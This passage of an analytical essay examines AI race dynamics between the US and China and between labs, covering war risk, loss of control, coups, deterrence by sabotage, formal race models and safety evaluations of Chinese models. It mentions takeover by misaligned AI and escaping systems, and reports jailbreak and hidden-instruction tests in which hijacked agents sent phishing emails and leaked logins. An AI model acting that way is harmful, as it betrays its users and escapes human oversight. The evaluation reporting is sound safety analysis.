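Researchers disagree about how likely such an attack is. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict, though players in a game don't face the destruction of a real war. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful. They point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that an attack might not stop the other side's program, and that it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. They think war becomes more likely if one side's AI is visibly improving itself very quickly. They also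 worry about Taiwan, which makes many advanced chips and over which China and the United States could already end up fighting.

Rendall and colleagues describe another route to war that does not depend on superintelligence. A race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides could enter a confrontation believing they would win. This route seems more plausible than a planned strike on a data centre, because it requires only ordinary military AI and a misjudgement.

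The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure that protects a nuclear arsenal. If he is right, China has less reason to attack, and the United States also has less reason to race, because winning would not give it a decisive advantage.

### Losing control of the prize

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence, but they argue that the danger is greater if the strong version is true. An AI that could overwhelm every army would be the worst kind to lose control of. Losing control would also be more likely, because one state can pull decisively ahead only if its AI improves too fast for other states to keep up or interfere. Such fast progress leaves researchers little time to check whether methods that controlled the last model still work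 on the next one, and a race tempts governments to move resources from control to capability.

Trump believes that winning in AI means winning altogether, and also that nobody needs to worry about AI taking over. These could both be true if very powerful AI turns out to be reliably obedient, but that would need evidence, and his own administration's plan describes today's models as poorly understood.

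A rational state might still take the risk. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it would have a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it built one, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so building is the safer choice. Waiting would be better if an agreement brought the chance of China building one below 10 percent, or if the United States learned that its own risk of losing control was above 20 percent.

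Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue against racing, describe another reply from its supporters. On this view, safety researchers need advanced models to study because results from weaker ones may not carry over, and advanced models could do some of the research themselves, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. Gan's model of racing companies instead assumes that a year of safety research today lowers the danger at every later stage. The reply is a fair argument for continuing to build stronger models, but a weaker one for building them as fast as possible, since researchers also need time with each model before its successor arrives.

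AI could lead to catastrophe even if it obeys the people who control it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five routes to a disaster on the scale of 100 million deaths: a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse by whoever controls an obedient one, preventive war, a series of shocks that society cannot absorb, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems under the pressure of competition. These routes depend on largely separate assumptions, so doubting that a takeover is plausible is not a reason to dismiss the other four.

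### Power at home, and the price of an authoritarian lead

Even if a race to superintelligence avoided war and produced an obedient AI, it could go badly for the winning country's citizens. An AI that gave the United States power over every other country would also give whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, power over other Americans. Katzke and Futerman argue that this would make a coup far more likely to succeed. Someone who seizes power today needs the obedience of soldiers, who can refuse an illegal order. An AI would refuse only if its developers had built it to, and Congress and the public would have little chance to insist on that if the project were secret and hurried.

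The usual defence is that a Chinese victory would be worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake. An authoritarian government that no one could challenge might abolish free elections well beyond its own borders and make its control of the population permanent. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by the United States would be preferable as long as the country remained a liberal democracy, but they doubt that it would.

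The case for racing China to develop AI depends on how much safer people would be under an American monopoly than under a Chinese one, and on whether that difference outweighs the extra danger of the race. The case is strongest if China is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted in that case, but they find such certainty implausible and add that American policy affects what China does.

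### Could both sides hold back?

If each country would race no matter what the other did, talk of restraint would be pointless. This is how the choice looks to advocates of racing, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think that it is really a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back but will race if it expects the other to. The table gives their illustrative payoffs from one country's point of view:

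| Game and choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 4 | 2 |
| Trust dilemma: hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma: race | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing scores higher in both columns, so even complete trust in the rival gives no reason to hold back. In the trust dilemma, the choice depends on p, the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent.

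Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect. This is right for their numbers, but the result is sensitive to them. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each side would need to be more than 50 percent confident that the other would show restraint.

The games also don't show which of them applies, because that depends on whether racing alone is better or worse than mutual restraint, and the two sides disagree about that. Someone who fears war, loss of control and a coup will rate racing alone lower than someone who expects to win safely.

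Defenders of racing also doubt that anyone could verify an agreement. Katzke and Futerman discuss a general problem with arms control, which is that inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see military secrets. Inspection works best when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and is not yet part of the economy. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general does not meet these conditions, but they believe a superintelligence project would, because it would need enormous data centres that other countries could observe from a distance.

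This distinction was easier to draw in 2024. Anthropic's business plan now relies on AI doing AI research, and a data centre doing that work looks much the same from above as one answering customers' questions. Katzke and Futerman would also use whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring features built into chips. They admit that control becomes harder if developers learn to train models across many sites or with much less compute, and Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. Distrust of verification is therefore reasonable, but it is as much a reason to develop better methods as it is to race.

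### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that cannot trust its rival might still be able to stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any country makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with secret cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. The threat of sabotage deters countries from trying. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the great powers are already in this situation because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage. The proposed strategy combines deterrence with keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors and using AI to strengthen each country's economy and armed forces.

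The proposal uses the danger of war as a safeguard. It also partly addresses the fear of an authoritarian lead, because the United States would not have to reach superintelligence first if it could prevent China from reaching it. But China could do the same to the United States, so the proposal supports staying strong enough to deter a rival while giving less reason to hope for a lasting advantage.

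It is less clear whether it would work. Deterrence requires both sides to recognise the forbidden act, and AI progress is difficult to measure from outside. A cyberattack might only delay a project, while a missile attack on a nuclear power could start the war the policy is meant to prevent. Leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are also unlikely to make believable threats about it.

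Hendrycks and colleagues do not defend an all-out race. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, they warn that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control", and compare this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but think carefully designed deterrence might have a place alongside cooperation.

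### A race without a finish line

A race needs a finish line, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody speaks of a "GDP race", because countries can go on growing forever. In their view, only a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world, could clearly serve as the finish line in AI. If no country gains that advantage, the country that comes second can catch up later, and other countries can join together to resist the leader.

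The White House compares AI competition to the space race, which had a visible endpoint in the moon landing. Having the largest AI ecosystem is more like having the largest economy, because a country has to defend that position every year. If AI spreads gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, the country that uses it best may gain more than the one that invents it. China's AI+ targets make more sense in that kind of competition than in a race to build superintelligence.

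The objection does not remove every reason for speed. A lead of a few months could matter in cyber conflict, where a state might get into its rival's systems before the rival could detect it. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country could enter a crisis without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems. But a temporary advantage has to be renewed, so this reason for speed never goes away. That is a problem for Trump's claim that winning would help with the risks, because a government can't put off safety until it has won if the race has no end.

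Leads are also hard to keep because knowledge leaks. Soviet spies obtained key information from the Manhattan Project, and AI developers can lose theirs through stolen weights, published research and distillation. An advantage in compute is harder to steal than an advantage in ideas, because a country that steals a model still needs chips to run it, and a great many of them to serve millions of users or carry out thousands of military tasks.

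Some AI research is worth letting rivals have, because no country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and they want governments to share solutions to alignment in the same way. But a more controllable AI is also a more useful weapon. The White House funds interpretability research mainly because the armed forces need AI they can rely on, and it may not want China's armed forces to have it too.

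## The argument from a less careful rival

Someone who fears AI may still want to build it quickly if they think a competitor who cares less about safety would otherwise lead. This argument makes safety a reason for speed, so a person can accept it without wanting profit or power from AI.

People have reasoned this way about other technologies. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy all complex life. His calculations turned out to be flawed, but the physicists stayed worried until the first test in 1945 (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, *Safety Not Guaranteed*). The United States built the bomb partly because it feared that Nazi Germany was building one too. Germany had surrendered by the time of the test, so this reason for accepting the risk no longer applied.

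### What is wrong with the rival?

The argument changes with the complaint against the rival.

If the rival neglected alignment, it would build an AI that it could not control. The catastrophe would hurt the rival as much as anyone, so it too has an interest in safety and might accept warnings or free safety research.

The rival may instead control its AI perfectly and use it to dominate other people. Better alignment doesn't help in this case, because a dictator with an obedient AI is more dangerous than one whose AI keeps failing. The danger depends on the rival's intentions and on whether courts, voters or colleagues could stop it.

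The rival may instead simply be under commercial pressure. Its managers mean no harm and may employ good safety researchers, but they time product releases to meet market demand. AI companies are in a weak position to criticize a rival for this, because they usually need customers and investors too.

The complaint that a rival is careless about safety and the complaint that it wants to rule others need separate evidence. A company with sloppy safety testing may have no wish to rule anybody, and an authoritarian government might test its models carefully.

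### "Someone other than Google"

OpenAI began with this argument. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In the same email, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would earn what a start-up might pay. His choice of a nonprofit suggests that he objected to Google mainly because it was a business.

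In 2016, Musk wrote that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*.

Two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, later raised the same fear about Musk himself. In an email in *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, they agreed that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". For that reason, they told Musk that OpenAI should not have "a structure where you could become a dictator". Their objection applies to anyone who races to keep power from people they distrust.

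The founders did plan some checks on themselves. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity".

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI also worried that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. But OpenAI also made a case for staying in front, arguing that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

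By 2023 Altman was applying the argument to a rival country. He warned the US Senate that regulation could slow American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress", a remark quoted by Mateusz, a researcher who wrote about the AI race for Convergence Analysis. Advocates of racing usually assume that China would keep developing AI even if the US slowed down, as Altman had assumed in 2015 that AI would be developed anyway.

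Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company describes its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Altman had written much the same about Google, but the others now included OpenAI. Musk also later founded his own AI company. People who wanted a safer alternative to the leading developers have thus added at least three companies to the race.

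### A test of the argument

A little arithmetic can show when the argument works. The following test comes from no published source, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose two developers are racing, and whichever finishes first determines the risk of catastrophe. The risk is u if our developer finishes first and r if the rival does. Our developer's chance of finishing first is p, so:

total risk = p × u + (1 − p) × r

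If our developer speeds up, its chance of being first rises by q. But everyone now has less time for safety work, which adds d to the risk no matter who wins:

new total risk = (p + q) × u + (1 − p − q) × r + d

Subtracting one line from the other leaves a simple condition. Speeding up lowers the total risk only if

q × (r − u) > d

Suppose our developer puts its own risk at 10 percent and the rival's at 30 percent, and each has an even chance of finishing first. The total risk is then 20 percent. If speeding up raises our developer's chance of finishing first from 50 to 70 percent, the total falls to 16 percent before counting the added danger, d. Speeding up is therefore worthwhile only if d is less than 4 points.

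The rival's carelessness is thus only part of the case for speeding up. Even if a developer is right that its rival is three times as dangerous, hurrying could make the world less safe, either because it barely changes who wins or because it adds too much danger itself.

The gain must also come from overtaking the careless rival. If half of the 20 points come from overtaking a third developer that is as careful as ours, only 10 points count and the break-even falls to 2. Anthropic does not improve safety in this sense by taking the lead from an equally careful company.

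Our developer also has a stake in the answer its estimates give. If its own risk is really 20 percent, the benefit is half as large as it thought. The misuse version is especially open to exaggeration, because a developer who thinks the rival's victory would be almost as bad as the end of the world will put r near 100 percent. With r at 90 percent, the break-even rises to 16 points, which makes nearly any amount of haste seem justified.

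Our developer may have better ways to reduce the danger from the rival than speeding up. If sharing safety research lowered r from 30 to 20 percent, the total risk would fall by 5 points with the race still even. That is more than our developer could achieve by speeding up, even if its haste added no danger. Sharing research works only if the worry is that the rival will fail to align its AI, since the research would also help a rival that wanted to become a dictator.

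### When both sides believe it

Now suppose that the rival makes the same calculation. It also thinks that its own risk is 10 percent and the other side's is 30, and each developer's haste adds 3 points. Either of them would then estimate the total risk as follows:

| | Other developer keeps its pace | Other developer speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Keep own pace | 20% | 27% |
| Speed up | 19% | 26% |

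The two developers care only about safety, yet they face a prisoner's dilemma. Speeding up looks better to each of them in both columns, so both do it. Their gains in position cancel out, but the 6 points of added danger remain. Each then estimates the risk at 26 percent, when it would have been 20 percent if neither had sped up.

The two developers cannot both be right that the other is more dangerous. If each carries a 20 percent risk, neither's haste brought any benefit. If one of them is right, only its haste would have helped, but outsiders would need evidence about what each developer does to tell which one it is, since both make the same claim.

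The same applies to countries. If racing provokes the opponent to race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, a country that expects to gain 20 points may gain only a few, while both sides' haste creates more danger than it expected.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promised about rivals

OpenAI's promise to step aside fits this test. If the other project is just as careful, r equals u, and taking the lead from it brings no safety benefit to offset the danger of haste. A company that races only to beat careless rivals should therefore be willing to stop competing with a careful one. But the promise left OpenAI to judge whether another project shared its values and was close enough to AGI.

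OpenAI cited the promise again in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), presenting it and a cap on shareholders' returns as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Three years later OpenAI had dropped the promise, according to Euronews (2026), which compared the Charter with the company's new principles. In *Our principles*, OpenAI describes itself as "a much larger force in the world" than it was a few years ago and says it will be open about changes to its principles.

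According to Euronews, Altman wrote in the same month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things". He wanted to share the technology broadly so that nobody would have the ring. Sharing addresses the fear that one winner would dominate everyone else. It does less to address neglect of alignment, because giving more people a model that its developer cannot control does not make the model controllable.

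OpenAI had already made another of its commitments depend on what its rivals do. Its Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards it requires for models with dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may adjust those requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

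This clause concerns the level of protection, while the less-careful-rival argument concerns speed. The clause makes some sense for misuse, because OpenAI's refusal protects few people if criminals can already get the same dangerous help from another company's model. It makes less sense for loss of control, because an AI system that escapes adds a new danger even if another has already escaped. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one would influence the safeguards of all the others, even if they each kept theirs slightly stronger.

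In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The argument from a less careful rival supports this change, since a company that pauses in a close race may let such a rival finish first. A company with a long lead can pause and still finish first. But under the new condition, the promise no longer applies in close races, when companies are most tempted to hurry. Even competitors as careful as Anthropic can make a pause less likely by catching up.

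### Careful teams in a dangerous race

An early mathematical model of AI races helps explain why precautions might depend on having a lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. It began as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became a journal article in 2016.

Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ. The team then chooses its safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer of them. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

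A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity thus measures how strongly each team believes the misuse version of the argument.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε (epsilon), its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of another team is worth s × e, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε × s × e/μ. The cost is that the team's AI is less safe if it would have won anyway. That happens with probability 1/n, so the cost is ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, which gives:

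s = μ / (e × n)

If μ/(e × n) is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n), which rises with the number of teams (n) and the enmity between them (e). It falls as μ grows, because skill then matters more and teams gain less by skimping on precautions.

The danger also depends on what the teams know. With μ set at 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

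| Race | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Information does harm because a team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by cutting precautions. When all capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ (delta) is its lead over the second-best team and e is the enmity between teams. At that level, the second team gains nothing by cutting its own safety far enough to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader takes only 30 percent of full precautions, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety to 60 percent.

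The leader uses its lead to take precautions, and takes almost none when it has almost no lead. Anthropic's new condition for pausing follows similar logic. Armstrong and colleagues see the leader's behaviour as the reason a close race is dangerous.

These patterns have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. When enmity and μ are both low, public information can be safer than private information, though no information is always at least as safe as either.

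The model also weakens the less-careful-rival argument's assumption that a rival's carelessness comes from its character. All the teams in the model have the same values and the same dislike of disaster, yet they may still take hardly any precautions. A rival team could easily mistake this effect of the race for bad character. If a rival is careless because it is under pressure from competitors, speeding up will make it more careless.

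These numbers aren't predictions about real companies, since nobody knows μ or e for AI development. The model also covers only a single decision, while real developers can release a limited system, learn from it and change their minds. And much safety work improves a product instead of slowing it down. The findings about enmity and the number of teams are more robust. In Gan's model, which is built quite differently, danger also rises with the number of companies.

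### When a laggard gambles

Stafford and colleagues add the option of waiting. In their model, two states seek an advantage from a risky technology, and each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period a state may deploy the technology or wait, and chance may raise its knowledge by one level. A state that deploys can use a version at the limit of its knowledge, which is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster, or a weaker version that it understands better. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster.

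Each state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster, and −e if the other state wins, where e is the level of enmity. Enmity is always below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

Consider a leader at level 2 and a laggard at level 1. The laggard can deploy only at the limit of its knowledge, so acting now is dangerous. If it waits and catches up, it can deploy the same capability more safely. But while it waits, the leader may win. Whether it gambles depends mainly on two things:

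laggard's temptation = enmity × chance that its crude version settles the race

The laggard gambles if enmity is high enough and the crude version is useful enough, and otherwise it waits. Stafford and colleagues compare this with a running race, in which someone far behind gives up and someone level with the leader has too much to lose by cheating. A runner who is slightly behind may decide that cutting a corner is the last chance to win.

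A close race can therefore be safer than an unequal one. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives the opposite result when capabilities are public, because a small gap forces the leader to give up precautions immediately. In Stafford and colleagues' model, tied rivals can hold back because each still hopes to master the technology and win safely. Their result fits better with a technology that states can wait to deploy than with one where a month's delay decides the winner.

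In this model, a leader with a less careful rival can have a rational motive to deploy a risky technology early, because doing so may end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. This can be the safer choice from the leader's point of view, but the laggard's willingness to take risks has then led both states to take them. Stafford and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster hurts only the state that causes it. The leader then has no reason to prevent the laggard's mistakes, but competition still leads to risky deployment.

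Safety research can also make a disaster more likely. With enmity at 0.3, both states deploy at the limit of their knowledge if doing so carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Above 17 percent there is a safer equilibrium in which the laggard waits, and above about 20 percent the leader can wait too. A modest improvement, say from 21 to 16 percent, can therefore raise the overall risk because both states then deploy. Larger improvements still help, and so do small ones when enmity is so high that both states would have deployed anyway.

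This complicates the advice to share safety research with a careless rival. Sharing a large advance is likely to help, but a small one might only make the rival confident enough to deploy. Reducing enmity is safer, because in this model it never increases the danger. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest institutions that build trust, and they warn against treating their results as a general reason to help or hinder one side.

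### An experiment on falling behind

In July 2026 Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published an experiment that tested how people behave in such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* builds on a model from *To regulate or not* (2019), by Han and others, in which unsafe developers move faster and avoid the cost of precautions but risk a disaster of their own.

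The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Most of the others timed out or failed a comprehension test. Each player acted as a company and faced one opponent. In every round both chose at the same time:

- A safe move took the player 1 step forward.
- An unsafe move took the player 1.5 steps forward and earned more money in that round.

Each game lasted at least five rounds, and after each round from then on it had a 20 percent chance of ending. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, far more than the payments for each round. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The risk of a setback grew with the share of unsafe moves, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

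Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected players to be more careful with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60 percent, but both groups chose the unsafe move about 56 percent of the time. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk to predict unsafe moves, but it didn't. After seeing early results, they added the 10 percent group, whose players chose the unsafe move 64 percent of the time, a small to moderate difference.

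The findings about competition come from later, exploratory analysis. The clearest is that players copied each other. An unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by 1.8 to 2.4, depending on the statistical model, so a player otherwise equally likely to choose either move would choose the unsafe one 65 to 70 percent of the time. Even this result is somewhat uncertain. The type of analysis registered in advance allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, and it finds an effect less than half as large that narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

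Evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both players had just moved safely, being one step further behind raised a player's odds of an unsafe move by about 34 percent, which would turn an even chance into 57 percent. This result barely reaches statistical significance (p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for the player's first move, the increase is 27 percent and no longer significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe one, the estimated effect is reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely to move unsafely again. Across all players, falling behind had no clear effect.

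The experiment also cannot show that competition caused the unsafe moves. Every player had a rival and the same prize to win, so there was no comparison group that developed its technology alone. Players saw only the previous moves and the state of the race, so they could not tell whether their opponent was reckless by nature, or whether an unsafe move came from greed, fear or imitation.

Companies and states differ from these players in ways that could make them take more risk or less. A player who caused a setback lost a few pounds and hurt nobody else, while much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on outsiders, so a company might take more risk. But a company also has lawyers, safety staff and months to decide, and it can talk to its rivals or ask for regulation, whereas players had two minutes for each move and no way to make an agreement. States have even more at stake, and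 their leaders answer to people who may not share their view of the rival.

The copying is the result most likely to apply to real AI developers, because it also appears in many experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma and does not depend on the story about technology. A developer that thinks its rival is careless may therefore be partly seeing a response to its own behaviour. If it speeds up, it makes its rival more likely to act unsafely, and it can then cite the rival's response as proof that it was right to hurry.

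## Are the rivals less careful?

The less-careful-rival argument applies to China only if Chinese developers are more dangerous than American ones. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition between the two countries, argues that they are. Anthropic accepts that more researchers in China now worry about safety, but claims that Chinese companies' practices still fall short of those of American companies. It cites a test of a DeepSeek model, a count of Chinese companies that publish safety results, and an assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It also objects to Chinese companies releasing powerful open-weight models.

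This evidence covers several kinds of care, and a company can take one kind without another. It can test its models thoroughly and publish none of the results, or train a model to refuse dangerous requests and then publish weights from which anyone can remove the refusals. Neither the testing nor the training shows whether the company could keep control of a much stronger model. Anthropic competes with the companies it criticises, so its figures need checking against their sources.

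### Refusing dangerous requests

The best-known figures come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. One test used openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94 percent of them and the American models to 8 percent, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

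Anthropic reports these figures correctly. They measure how easily a known trick defeats a model's refusals, so they don't show how often DeepSeek helps someone who simply asks. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains, so the tests didn't include any filters in DeepSeek's own service.

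CAISI wrote that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and that it was not claiming any model was better overall, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was less cautious, announcing that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI dangerous. His department wants to promote American AI, which is a reason to be sceptical of the framing, but the gap between 94 and 8 percent is too large for framing to explain.

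The Kimi K2.5 claim is harder to check. Anthropic writes that an independent assessment from April 2026 found the model far less likely than American frontier models to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the text of its essay doesn't name the assessors or give the refusal rates. Even precise rates wouldn't show whether the model's answers could have helped anyone build a weapon.

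Tests of newer Chinese models have had more mixed results. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI sent the Beijing company's model 30 clearly malicious cyber requests, then tried them again with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) with no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones.

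The set-up favoured the American models. CAISI tested them with the protections of their public versions, including classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous content. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without added protections, as a user who downloaded them might, and it acknowledges that Z.ai's own service could give different results. The comparison is a fair test of what a criminal can obtain, but a poor measure of how carefully each company trained its model.

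A later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, was no more reluctant to build exploits. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that had no active defenders. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so the study can't show which country's models refuse more.

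### Resisting hijackers

An AI agent that reads email or documents may find instructions an attacker has hidden in them. In CAISI's 2025 test, agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

Ten months later, none of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system that kept devising new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more of them than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. The DeepSeek result from 2025 therefore doesn't apply to every Chinese developer in 2026. Comparing the two evaluations doesn't measure Chinese progress, though, because they used different tests and different companies' models.

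Hijacking tests measure how well a model protects its users, but not how well a company guards its unreleased weights against theft. Outsiders can rarely check that part of security.

### Giving the weights away

The leading companies in the two countries differ most clearly in whether they release their models' weights. Users of an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so CAISI treats its own results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse GLM-5.2. The developer also can't withdraw the copies if someone later finds a serious danger. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after the British and American assessment, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

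Openness has some safety benefits too. In *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Li Xiaojian, who runs the Beijing safety company Fangcun AI, argues that open weights let independent researchers examine a model more closely. This is a good argument when the aim is to find flaws, but a weaker one when a model has a dangerous ability, because publishing a finding doesn't remove the ability from copies already in use.

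American developers also release weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the American models in CAISI's 2025 comparison, is open-weight, and the White House encourages such releases. Soon after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that the difference between open and closed models was "overblown" for some security purposes, because a model's power mattered most. Anthropic later wrote in an essay that open release compounds the problem, which is consistent with Amodei's view if the models have since become powerful enough to worry about.

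Chinese practice may also be changing. Anthropic itself writes that Chinese companies seem to be keeping their best models private more often. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety, reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and a move by Kimi to curb cyber offence in October.

### What the companies publish

Anthropic claims in its essay that in 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety evaluation results, and that none had disclosed results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The essay does not identify who made the count, which companies were on the list or what counted as a result. The claim is plausible but hard to check from the essay alone.

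A larger count by the American research firm SemiAnalysis appeared in October 2026. It covered 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, had a published safety result for that specific model, and that only nine had one by launch day.

The percentage is so low partly because of how SemiAnalysis counted. It did not apply a main model's result to the model's other sizes and versions, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). A company that released a model in six sizes and published tests of only the largest would score one out of six. SemiAnalysis also warned against using the figures to rank companies, because companies name and count versions differently.

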